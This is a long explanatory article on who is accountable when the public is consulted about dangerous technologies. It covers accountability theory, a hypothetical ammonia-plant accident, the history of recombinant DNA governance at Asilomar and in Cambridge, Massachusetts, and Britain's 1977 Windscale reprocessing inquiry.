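# Who answers for the decision: public consultation on dangerous technologies, from recombinant DNA and nuclear power to frontier AI

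## What accountability means when the public is consulted

Public consultation is any organised request for the views of people outside government and the expert community before a decision. Governments, scientists and companies have often used it when a technology could do great harm. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents to advise it on experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Swedes voted on the future of nuclear power in 1980, and Britain held a national debate on genetically modified crops in 2003. Since 2022 several AI companies have asked samples of the public how their models should behave.

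Consultation methods range from a web form to a binding vote, but they all bring new people into a decision. If the technology later causes an accident, do those people share responsibility for it, or do the officials and companies who consulted them still bear all of it? The answer depends on which kind of responsibility is meant.

### Accountability and the kinds of responsibility

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives a widely used definition of accountability. It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. All of these elements are required, so a ministry that puts its files online is transparent, but it is not accountable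 in this sense until a particular body can question it about them.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, even if they are never imposed, because otherwise an account is only information that the actor chose to give. He defines consequences broadly, to include a fine, a minister's resignation or a career ended by bad publicity. The forum need not impose them itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

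Most public bodies answer to several forums at once, including parliaments, courts, auditors, professional associations and, more loosely, interest groups and the public. Each applies its own criteria. A regulator may satisfy a court that it followed the statute and still face hard questions from a parliamentary committee about why people were hurt.

Consultation does not meet the definition, as Bovens says explicitly. He was writing about the European Union, where the Commission had presented wider participation as a way to make itself more accountable. He argued that participation provides input before a decision, whereas accountability comes afterwards, and that consultation on its own lacks "the element of justification, judgement and consequences". The distinction is less clear in practice. Officials who expect hard questions later often behave differently beforehand, and a parliament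 can make a minister answer for how the ministry ran a consultation. But the people who filled in the forms or sat on the panel do not become a forum merely by being consulted.

Responsibility is a broader concept than accountability. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of it, adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, that apply well beyond AI. Causal responsibility means being a cause of an outcome, though not necessarily the main one. The paper counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient to produce the outcome. Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as an inspector's duty to inspect. Liability is exposure to legal sanction. Moral responsibility belongs to someone who was in a real sense the author of what happened, or who is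 open to moral criticism for it.

Someone who causes harm may not deserve blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. Blame is a judgement that other people make, and they can wrongly blame someone who neither caused the harm nor had any duty to prevent it. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) defines responsibility as contributing to an outcome, and accountability as having to answer for it or face sanctions. He argues that accountability should follow responsibility, because penalising the wrong people gives nobody a reason to take more care.

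### Many hands, blame avoidance and responsibilisation

Accountability often does not match responsibility, and one cause is the number of people involved. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson called this the "problem of many hands": when many officials contribute to a policy in many ways, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. He later used the example of the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers. Four years later, investigators and courts had not fully settled which companies and individuals were responsible. Thompson thinks the problem is real but that people give up too early on finding who was responsible. Even if no one person caused "the environmental harm", an inquiry can find who skipped a safety precaution while drilling the well. For failures that cannot be traced to individuals,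 he proposes naming overseers in advance to watch for faults in the organisation itself and answer for any they miss. A consultation involves even more people, because panel members, the people who ran the sessions, and the experts who testified all contribute too.

Blame avoidance means deliberately arranging a decision so that others share or take the blame if it goes wrong. For example, an official who refers a prisoner's early release to an expert commission can point to the commission if the prisoner reoffends. In *The Blame Game*, Christopher Hood describes how governments avoid blame through the way they present decisions and design organisations. He does not condemn all of it, because a dispute over blame sometimes establishes who was responsible. Consultation can serve the same purpose. In *Avoiding the Blame Game*, an article for the Consultation Institute, a British training body,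 Rhion Jones (2006) called blame avoidance one of the most persistent reasons for consulting and one that official strategies hardly ever mention. He summed up the attitude as "Yes, we know it's unpopular, but we did go to consultation over it". Jones was writing from experience and gave no count of cases. Experimenters have since tested whether the tactic reduces blame.

Responsibilisation moves a duty from an institution to ordinary people, who then have to manage the risk or answer for the choice. Flood protection is a standard case. Mees, Crabbé and colleagues (2016), in *Coproducing flood risk management through citizen involvement*, describe how European governments increasingly expect residents to protect their own properties. This can be reasonable, since a householder may be the best person to fit a flood barrier to the front door. It becomes a problem when people are given the duty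 without the means to carry it out. Begg, Walker and Whittle (2018), in *Power, responsibility and justice*, found that participation in flood management in England and Germany generally passed responsibility to local people at the expense of their power. Residents may not even know that they have the duty. Snel, Hegger and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking notions of residents' responsibility in flood risk governance*, compared practice in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands and found gaps between what residents thought they were responsible for and what governments assumed.

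### The main forms of consultation

The simplest form of consultation is the written call for comments. An authority publishes a proposal, and anyone may reply by a deadline. This costs little, but it favours established organisations, which have staff to write submissions. The OECD's *Planning, implementing, and evaluating a citizen participation process* (2022), guidance from an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, warns that open invitations of any kind disproportionately draw participants who are older, male, well-educated, affluent, white and urban.

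In a public inquiry, an inspector or judge hears evidence from supporters and opponents of a project, often over months and sometimes with cross-examination, and then reports to a minister. American-style public hearings are less formal, and people simply testify in turn. Phillips, Nyake and Shrma (2023), in *Democratic Engagement and Public Policy*, note that speakers at such hearings have no explicit way to influence the recommendations that follow.

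Citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies bring together a small group of lay people who hear witnesses, deliberate and agree on recommendations. A jury has roughly 12 to 20 members, while an assembly is larger and sits for longer. Organisers now usually recruit by lot. Under the procedure the OECD recommends, they send between 2,000 and 30,000 invitations to a random sample, then draw a second time from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in age, gender, location and social background. A deliberative poll also starts from a random sample, but it produces survey figures instead of recommendations. The organisers survey the participants, give them balanced material and time to discuss it with one another and with experts, then survey them again to see how opinion has moved. In a referendum every voter has equal influence but can choose only from the options on the ballot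 paper. The result may be binding on the government or only advisory.

Scholars and practitioners have ranked these methods by how much power they give the public. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put consultation on the fourth rung and classed it as a form of tokenism, because people get a hearing with no assurance that it will change anything. The International Association for Public Participation uses a scale with five steps: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Phillips and colleagues applied that scale to 82 publications from 1992 to 2014 on public engagement with science and technology. They found consulting in 73% of them and empowering, where the public makes the final decision, in 23%.

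The second figure may well be too high, because their version of the scale lists citizens' juries as an example of empowerment, yet most juries only recommend. A method's name is a poor guide to who makes the final decision, which depends on the terms the authority set. Another of their counts is more relevant to accountability. About two thirds of the publications dealt with engagement at the point of decision, but only 22% with carrying out a policy and 29% with evaluating it. On these numbers, authorities consult the public mostly early on, and much less often once there are results to judge.

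### Six questions about any consultation

Neither scale shows who has to answer for a decision that turns out badly. Six questions make this clear, and they apply equally to a city's vote on a laboratory and a company's survey about its AI model.

1. Who framed the question? Governments usually define the issue, set the questions and manage the process, as the OECD observes. A panel that has to say under what conditions a plant should open will find it hard to reply that the plant should not open at all.
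2. Who supplied the evidence? Lay participants depend on briefing papers and witnesses, which somebody else selects.
3. Who gave the advice? It may have been a panel, an expert committee or ten thousand strangers, and where there were several advisers they may have disagreed.
4. Who decided? This means whoever had the legal power to say no, whatever the advice was.
5. Who owed reasons, and to whom? The OECD tells authorities to give clear justifications when they do not use what citizens recommended. This is a duty to respond, though in guidance and not in law, and it has a gap: an authority that does what the panel wanted has, on that wording, nothing to justify.
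6. Who bore the consequences of error? Injury and punishment both count here, and they commonly fall on different people.

### One accident, two panels

Suppose a company applies to build an ammonia plant beside a river town. The national safety regulator draws twenty residents by lot and asks them under what conditions the plant should open. The regulator's staff write the question and choose the witnesses. The company's engineers supply the figures on how often storage tanks leak. After four weekends the panel votes fifteen to five in favour, the regulator issues the licence, and the plant opens. Six years later a tank splits and forty people go to hospital. Investigators find that the engineers left corrosion out of their calculations and that nobody at the regulator noticed.

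In the advisory version, the regulator could have refused the licence. It framed the question and chose the witnesses through whom the company supplied the figures that mattered. The panel gave advice and the regulator decided, so the head of the regulator owes reasons to parliament, and possibly to a court. The panel's support helps explain her decision but is a poor justification for it, because checking the figures was her agency's job, not the panel's. The company answers in court for the tank and for the engineers' omission. The townspeople bear the injuries, the company probably pays compensation, and the head of the regulator may lose her post. The panel members are at most a cause of the accident, and only if the regulator would have refused the licence without their vote.

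If a statute instead obliges the regulator to issue the licence whenever two thirds of the panel agree, and nothing else changes, the answers on framing, evidence and injury stay the same, but the twenty residents made the decision. They went home six years ago, Parliament cannot dismiss them, and no law requires them to explain their votes. This is the familiar complaint that people chosen by lot answer to nobody. Blaming them would be harsh in any case, because they had no more reason to suspect the corrosion figures than the person at the switch had to expect an explosion.

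The head of the regulator can truthfully tell the parliamentary committee that she had no power to refuse the licence. She still has to answer for the wording of the question, the choice of witnesses and six years of inspections, but not for the licence itself. The company's position in court hardly changes. The legislators who passed the statute owe voters reasons for giving a panel the last word, though some voters will have forgotten that the statute exists. An official could also tell the forty people in hospital that their own neighbours chose the plant. That would be a clear case of responsibilisation, because the neighbours had the vote but neither the training nor the time to check a corrosion estimate.

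The statute could have closed part of the gap by creating the kind of overseer Thompson proposes. If it had required one named officer to certify the technical evidence before the panel voted, the committee would know whom to call.

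## Recombinant DNA: scientists, a city and its residents, 1974 to 1977

In 1976, a group of residents advised the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, on recombinant DNA. Like the panel in the advisory version of the ammonia plant case, they could recommend but not decide. By the time they took up the question, molecular biologists had been arguing about the hazards for five years, and the federal government had just issued safety rules that largely followed the biologists' proposals.

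### What the technique was and what people feared

Researchers make recombinant DNA using enzymes that cut DNA, leaving "sticky ends". Fragments with matching ends will join even if they come from different species. The researchers then put the joined DNA into a host cell, usually a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides. By mid-1973, a group of Californian scientists including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had copied frog DNA in bacteria.

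The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Laboratories used the K12 strain, which most biologists believed could no longer survive outside a laboratory culture. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to test whether K12 would take up genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can turn human cells in culture malignant (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Microbiologists feared that the altered bacteria might come into contact with ordinary *E. coli* in someone's intestines and create a health hazard. They urged Berg to cancel the experiment, and he did so early in 1972.

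Another worry was the "shotgun" experiment, in which a researcher cuts up an organism's whole genome and inserts fragments whose functions nobody knows. Some scientists also thought that bacteria carrying the gene for an animal protein might set off a damaging immune reaction in people. Nobody had measured how likely these harms were, and many of the people doing the experiments were poorly qualified to guess. The microbiologist Norton Zinder recalled that most of them had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual procedures for protecting an investigator from infection.

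### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In July 1974 Berg and ten other researchers published a letter asking colleagues to put off two types of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the first as giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and the second as linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. The signatories asked for caution, but not a delay, in joining other animal DNA to plasmids. They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines. The letter had no legal force.

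About 140 people, most of them American scientists, attended the meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, also mentions company and government representatives and 16 journalists. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the four participants from outside science recalls being there to warn the researchers how severely society would punish them "if some Frankenstein bug escaped". The organisers invited outsiders to talk about liability, but nobody to speak for the people who might fall ill.

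The participants discussed how the research could go ahead safely, and hardly touched on whether it should. They left biological weapons out of the discussion, although the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme. Cobb (2025) reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. The participants did not debate money either. A few weeks earlier, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had quietly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the application had become public, the whole exercise would have looked like a way of getting rich.

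Ethical questions had also dropped out of the discussion. At the start of the decade, the public debate had been about whether anyone should engineer human beings. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces how fears of escaping microbes and disputes over regulation replaced that debate. Shortly before the conference, Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to remind Berg that scientists had themselves called for public discussion of the moral and political questions. The Boston chapter of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter saying that decisions about the research "cannot be made without public participation".

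Berg later gave part of the reason for keeping the matter among scientists, writing that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*). Cobb likewise concludes that most participants accepted rules because they expected federal regulation to be worse. This does not make their concern about safety insincere, since they had stopped some of their own experiments before anyone outside asked them to, but they were choosing who would regulate them as well as how.

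### From a promise to federal guidelines

Participants at the conference agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The NIH advisory committee turned this principle into detailed guidelines and produced a draft in December 1975. Two months later the NIH director took the draft to a special meeting that included people from law and ethics as well as science, and he released the final version on June 23, 1976.

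The guidelines forbade some experiments and required a combination of physical and biological containment for others. Physical containment ran from P1, which required little more than ordinary laboratory practice, to P4. A P3 laboratory had restricted entry and lower air pressure than the surrounding building, so that air flowed inwards. P4 added air locks, showers, clothing changes and waste treatment. Biological containment meant using organisms unlikely to survive if they escaped. The EK2 standard, for example, required a specially weakened form of *E. coli*.

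Park and Thacher (1977) complained in *Dealing With Experts* that the committee consisted mostly of scientists who already used the technique or planned to. They were writing for the magazine of Science for the People and did not claim to be neutral, but the conflict of interest was real because the committee was deciding what its own members could do. The guidelines also applied only to government-funded work, so a drug company could ignore them.

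### Cambridge takes up the question

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in its biology building. In February 1976 it announced a public meeting in the classified advertisements of the local newspaper, describing a plan to "renovate" space for research on cells, tumours, viruses and plasmids. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history drawn from local archives, the advertisement did not mention recombinant DNA and few people came. Several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, and some invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to a later meeting. On June 8 the weekly *Boston Phoenix* ran the story on its cover. The city manager told the paper that the city had no reason to get involved, because nobody had raised a health issue.

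Mayor Alfred Vellucci thought otherwise. He had often picked fights with Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He called a hearing for June 23, which turned out to be the day the NIH released its guidelines. According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he opened it by telling the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning that they should spell out their abbreviations because most people in the room were not scientists.

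Vellucci asked whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any town than in a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most densely populated cities. He asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were in Brookline, where the dean lived, and the dean admitted he would sympathise with the mayor. Scheffler argues that such exchanges changed the legal position as well as the mood, by turning recombinant DNA from a matter of research policy, as it had been at Asilomar and the NIH, into a matter of public health. Massachusetts law gave cities broad powers to prevent anything that might cause sickness within their limits, so the council could block the experiments whatever the NIH thought.

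After a second hearing on July 7, the city council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Scheffler describes the pause as covering all recombinant DNA work in the city, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written within weeks of the vote, reports that only P3 and P4 experiments stopped, while work at lower levels continued at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The group was complaining that this work continued, so it had no reason to understate the moratorium. It also complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers, including opponents, at both hearings.

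### A board of residents

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Sullivan (1976) explained his choice of members in a letter to the council on August 6. He decided against combining supporters and opponents of the research with neutral citizens, as some people had urged, because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also decided against appointing biologists and geneticists, whom others wanted because the subject was so technical. The matter had reached the city through a dispute among scientists, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken a position. He also mentioned the problems that could arise from "scientists who have a self interest in experimentation controlling the experimentation".

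He reasoned that scientists could serve as witnesses but not as judges, and he wanted the judges to be Cambridge residents with no stake in the outcome. He picked the residents himself, whereas organisers of citizens' juries now draw lots. Park and Thacher admired the board but warned that such a method works only as well as the official who uses it.

Accounts disagree about how many members the board had. Park and Thacher list nine by occupation and Sullivan's letter names nine people, but an anniversary article in Cambridge Day (2026) gives seven. The chairman at first was Francis Comunale, the city's Commissioner of Health and Hospitals, whom the board was supposed to advise. Park and Thacher report that he gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left eight voting members. Accordingly, *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton's January 1977 report for Harvard's student newspaper,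 describes an eight-person board under a new chairman, Daniel Hayes.

Hayes was a businessman and former mayor. The other voting members were:

- Mary Nicoloro, a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- Sister Mary Lucille Banach, secretary to the board of a Catholic hospital
- Sheldon Krimsky, who worked on urban and environmental policy at Tufts University
- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
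- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor
- John Brusch, a doctor certified in infectious diseases
- Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker

This makes four women and four men, which matches Park and Thacher's remark that the sexes were equally represented. None of the eight did research in molecular biology, but several knew a good deal about hospitals, disease or city politics. At least one had sympathies in the dispute. Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People.

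Sullivan asked the board one main question: whether P3-level research in Cambridge might have "any adverse effect on public health within the City". Its members were to study the NIH guidelines, containment methods, laboratory monitoring and plans for accidents such as fires. They could hire consultants with his approval and request documents from the universities, but could not compel anyone to produce them. The question did not cover what the technique might eventually do to people or society, or who would profit.

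The members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. Krimsky wrote afterwards that many assurances of safety rested on analogy and evolutionary theory, with little hard data. He also wrote that some members doubted whether tests under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory.

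The board sent its report to the commissioner on December 21, 1976. It found unanimously that P3 research could proceed under the NIH guidelines with further precautions. The Crimson calls the additions only slightly stricter than the federal rules, while Park and Thacher call them significantly stricter. The members also wanted the federal government to extend the guidelines to industry and to keep a register of laboratory workers, so that researchers could look for diseases that took years to appear. They acknowledged that the larger philosophical issues lay outside their charge, but wrote that decisions about hazardous research "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

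When Hayes presented the report to the council on January 5, scientists on both sides of the debate praised it. George Wald, who opposed the research, admired how the board had educated itself. Matthew Meselson, who supported it, had one reservation. The board wanted every P3 experiment to use an EK2 host, a combination he thought safe enough for P4 work. Hayes answered that the NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the extra precaution would be only a small burden on researchers.

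### What the city required

On February 7, 1977, the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, then adopted the board's recommendations by nine votes to none. Vellucci voted with the majority, but Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that he also filed an affidavit recording his strong opposition. He could therefore cite either the vote or the affidavit later, depending on how the research turned out.

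The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for all recombinant DNA experiments in the city. It made no exception for private money, so it closed the gap that left companies free elsewhere. Each institution also had to:

- write a manual of its procedures, submit it to the city for review, and train all laboratory staff in safety
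- include on its own biohazards committee a representative of the technicians and at least one community member with no ties to the institution, whom the city's Health Policy Board should approve
- use at least an EK2 host for every P3 experiment
- check the purity of its bacterial strains and test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics
- try in good faith to detect whether organisms were surviving in laboratory workers, including in their intestines
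- investigate every unusual illness among those workers and report it to the commissioner
- keep P2 and P3 premises effectively free of rodents and insects

The council created a Cambridge Biohazards Committee to supervise all this. Its members would be the commissioner and the chair of the Health Policy Board, or their stand-ins, and at least three people appointed by the city manager. It would review every research proposal, inspect laboratories, receive regular reports from the institutions' committees and set up a way for staff to report violations. Offenders faced a fine of $200 for each day of violation, and the commissioner could close the laboratory, which was a far greater threat to a university than the fine.

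The council banned any experiment that the NIH considered too hazardous for a P3 laboratory with an EK2 host. If the NIH later lowered the containment level for an experiment, researchers in Cambridge still needed the city committee's approval, which addressed Hayes's worry about such downgrading.

Before 1977, a Harvard biologist answered to a university committee and to the NIH, which funded the work. The city then became a forum in Bovens's sense, because its officials could question the university, judge its conduct and penalise it. The biohazards committee advised the commissioner, who could close a laboratory, and the councillors answered to voters for the rules. The members of the review board had no further duty to answer to anyone, although Hayes expected the council to call him back to explain the proposals. Laboratory workers and neighbours still bore the risk of infection, and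 the ordinance offered them no compensation.

### How well the arrangement held

Scientists soon felt the restrictions. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT who had signed the 1974 letter, complained to the university's provost that he wanted to do experiments that were "legal by NIH" but forbidden in Cambridge. His complaint suggests that the city's additions to the NIH rules were more than slight for at least some laboratories. The new public health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, conceded that biologists felt handicapped. He wrote that if safe enough organisms did not exist, the rule was a motivation to create them.

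The city's oversight later broke down for administrative reasons. In 1978 the city passed another ordinance that accidentally repealed the rules, and by the spring of 1979 the biohazards committee had lost so many members that its chair said no properly constituted committee remained. The repeal came to light in 1980, when Biogen, a biotechnology company, wrote to the city about opening a laboratory. Harvard and MIT still had to follow the NIH guidelines as a condition of their grants, but a company without federal grants would have answered to nobody for its recombinant DNA work.

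Instead of taking advantage of this, Biogen negotiated new rules with the city, which the council passed in April 1981. The company agreed to inspections and health monitoring at its own expense. Its managers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and they preferred known rules to a fight in another town. The Genetics Institute, another new company, had meanwhile tried to set up in neighbouring Somerville, which had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to question its scientists, the city would not issue a permit, and the company gave up the site.

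In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said the organism was not dangerous, but its president had to answer pointed questions from city officials and took water samples from the sewers. No comparable local authority existed when scientists met at Asilomar.

Congress considered several bills in the late 1970s but passed none, so the NIH guidelines remained the main national control. At the end of 1978 Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, enlarged the NIH's advisory committee and appointed public members to it, including Krimsky. Cambridge's biohazards committee, now called the Biosafety Committee, still operates. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) still requires strict conformity with the NIH guidelines.

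### Was self-regulation a success?

*Pathogen Security*, an article on controls over dangerous microbes, defends the Asilomar conference as a precedent for scientists governing themselves without a statute. Guidelines can change as knowledge improves, whereas laws are slow to amend. Many laboratories outside the federal system also adopted the recombinant DNA guidelines. The article concludes that scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting first.

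That is true of Congress but not of Cambridge, where the council legislated two years after Asilomar. Scheffler counts ninety communities around Boston that had their own recombinant DNA rules by 2024. The same region became the densest biotechnology cluster in the world, which is evidence against the fear that outside control would cripple the field. The rules may not have caused that growth, since companies had other strong reasons to settle near Harvard and MIT.

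Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA research anywhere in fifty years. Both the scientists who thought the danger was small and those who wrote the containment rules can cite this record in their support. It shows that most of the research could proceed safely, but it does little to settle who should have made that judgement when nobody knew the answer.

The historian of science Hurlbut objects to self-regulation by scientists for a different reason. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), he argues that it may win public acquiescence for a while but has "engendered reactive distrust" in the long run. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan, criticises the choice of issues at the Asilomar conference. She says the conference strengthened the beliefs that only people with the relevant scientific expertise should guide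 regulation and that physical risk should come first (reported in *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, Ford School of Public Policy, 2025). Western scientists were then unprepared when governments and farmers elsewhere objected to engineered crops because of patents or their experience of colonial rule.

The 1975 agenda supports Parthasarathy's argument, and the Cambridge board suggests that adding residents would not have been enough. Its members were independent of the universities, but Sullivan's question confined them to physical risk almost as strictly as the organisers had confined the scientists. They noted this limit in their report but had no authority to go beyond it.

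Hurlbut's claim about distrust is harder to assess, because the pause alarmed people. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, recalls that many took it as an admission that the work was dangerous. At the Somerville meeting, an alderman asked why residents should be calm about something that had frightened the scientists five years earlier. Public opposition in Cambridge had faded by 1982, when nobody came to contest Biogen's plans to expand. The city had rules and an inspector by then, but Biogen was also promising jobs and taxes, and it is impossible to say which mattered more.

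### Fifty years later

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the 50th anniversary of the 1975 conference. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that the historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, told them that people remember it in three incompatible ways: as responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of research, and as an elitist attempt to escape regulation. Each version is useful in argument, particularly now that people invoke Asilomar for technologies as different as genome editing and AI.

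The organisers invited social scientists, activists, Indigenous participants and young researchers. They also put biological weapons on the agenda, along with other subjects that the first conference had left out. The participants' interests were too varied for a single statement, so they wrote short documents called entreaties, or earnest requests for consideration, and published the 27 that at least a tenth of them endorsed. Cobb, who attended, thought this was a reasonable way to begin a longer argument, and pointed out that the scientists in 1975 had a single, limited aim that they could settle by a vote.

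Brigitte Nerlich was less satisfied. In *Asilomar 1975 and 2025*, an August 2026 post on the blog Making Science Public, she used the philosophy of language to compare the two outcomes. In 1975 the scientists made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into rules. The 2025 entreaties ask others to act and commit their signatories to nothing, so a regulator has nothing to ratify. With twenty-seven overlapping requests, it is also hard to hold any particular person to account. This is the problem of many hands in a new setting, and it arose partly because the organisers had responded to the old complaint about exclusion.

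Nerlich's contrast is convincing up to a point, though the promise of 1975 became enforceable only because the NIH controlled the scientists' grants. She thinks the public was mainly an audience at both conferences, and she does not present the first as a model of public involvement.

In *Recombining Representation*, a 2026 essay in *Science*, Campos turns to the people who refused that role. He revisits the Cambridge hearing, where one protester's sign read "No recombination without representation". Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, an account of the essay, emphasises the review board's months of work after the hearing and says the board's policies helped make the city a centre of biotechnology. But when Biogen applied to open its laboratory in 1980, a former member of the board told the city, as "Mrs. Average Citizen", that she and her neighbours in East Cambridge were "very,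 very frightened", and that industry was once again bringing its plans to people who knew nothing about them.

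## Nuclear inquiries and referendums, 1974 to 1987

Cambridge had to create its own authority over recombinant DNA, but several authorities already oversaw nuclear plants before anyone consulted the public. In most Western countries an operator, often a state-owned company, applied to build a reactor, a safety regulator assessed the design, and a minister or government agency decided. In the 1970s a British operator needed three kinds of consent: a licence from the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate covering the plant's design, construction and operation; authorisation from two ministers for any radioactive discharges; and planning permission for the buildings, normally from the local council.

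Nuclear projects got public hearings because they needed planning permission. A minister could "call in" an important application and decide it himself instead of leaving it to the council. An inspector then held a public inquiry in the area and advised the minister, who could accept or reject the advice. Most such inquiries dealt with roads, factories and housing, but one in 1977 dealt with plutonium.

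### The application at Windscale

Windscale, now called Sellafield, is a nuclear site on the coast of Cumbria in north-west England. In late 1974 its operator, the state-owned British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL), announced that it wanted to build a new plant there to reprocess spent reactor fuel. Spent fuel is about 97% uranium, up to 1% plutonium and 2 to 3% intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing separates the three chemically so that the uranium and plutonium can be reused in reactors, though the plutonium can also be used in a bomb.

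Windscale had reprocessed metal fuel from Britain's older reactors since 1952. The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant, or THORP, would handle oxide fuel from newer reactors. Its capacity would be 1,200 tonnes a year, about double what Britain needed, and BNFL planned to sell the rest to foreign customers, mainly in Japan.

Cumbria County Council was inclined to approve the plan for THORP, but in December 1976 Peter Shore, the environment secretary, announced that he would call it in. He later told the House of Commons that BNFL, much of British industry, many trade unions and the Japanese government had disliked the prospect of delay. He said he had wanted an inquiry because he lacked the information for a reasoned decision and believed that major nuclear developments needed public scrutiny.

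### How the inquiry worked

When an MP asked for the inquiry's terms of reference, Shore replied that planning inquiries do not have any. He had instead issued a list of relevant points, printed in Hansard (1977), the official record of Parliament. The list began with public safety and "other aspects of the national interest" and ended with housing, and the inspector could add anything else he thought relevant. This brief was much wider than the Cambridge board's.

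The inspector was a High Court judge, Mr Justice Parker. His two assessors, or expert advisers, were Sir Edward Pochin, a specialist in radiation protection, and Sir Frederick Warner, a chemical engineer. Parker (1978), in *The Windscale Inquiry*, reduced the dispute to three questions. Should Britain reprocess its oxide fuel? If so, should it do so at Windscale? And should the plant be twice the size needed for British fuel, so that it could take foreign fuel? Objectors could therefore argue against the plant itself as well as its location. The questions did not include whether Britain should have nuclear power, though that issue lay behind much of the argument.

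Parker sat for 100 days between June and November 1977 in the civic hall at Whitehaven, a few miles from the site. He heard 146 witnesses, all on oath and open to cross-examination, and received about 1,500 documents. Before BNFL presented its case, he let every party make a short opening speech, so that objectors would not have to wait weeks to put their main points to the public. When one group asked him to move the inquiry somewhere more central, he refused, because the people most affected lived nearby and should be able to attend.

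The objectors included Friends of the Earth, the Town and Country Planning Association, the government of the Isle of Man and several groups of local residents. Some wanted outright refusal, others a delay or stricter conditions. Friends of the Earth argued mainly that sending plutonium back to foreign customers would bring more countries close to having nuclear weapons, and it asked for a delay of at least ten years. BNFL answered that countries that could not buy the service from Britain would build their own reprocessing plants, with fewer safeguards. Other objectors disputed the need for the plant, its finances, the radiation estimates and the independence of the regulators.

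The objectors paid their own costs. Shore had told MPs that he saw no reason to depart from the usual policy that each party does so (Hansard, 1977). Parker accepted that BNFL had far greater resources, but thought that the objectors had between them covered every issue. He added that a fully argued case against such a project was "plainly in the public interest", and that Friends of the Earth doubted it could afford another. He drew the government's attention to the problem but made no recommendation. Even the county council had to pay for the hall, the telephones and the sound equipment, although most of the argument concerned national policy.

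### What Parker recommended

Parker answered yes to all three questions and recommended that the government grant permission without delay. He reasoned that spent fuel would keep accumulating whatever was decided, and that storing it indefinitely would leave later generations with more plutonium to guard. If Britain was going to reprocess eventually, it was safer to begin while the quantities were small. Windscale already had the facilities and 25 years of data on where its discharges went. Foreign contracts would pay for a larger plant, and he thought that refusing them would breach the spirit of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised other countries access to civil nuclear technology.

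He did not rest the case on local employment. BNFL expected 1,000 permanent jobs over ten years, but he estimated that only about 165 would go to unemployed people and school leavers. He thought this a real benefit, but far too small to justify any exceptional risk.

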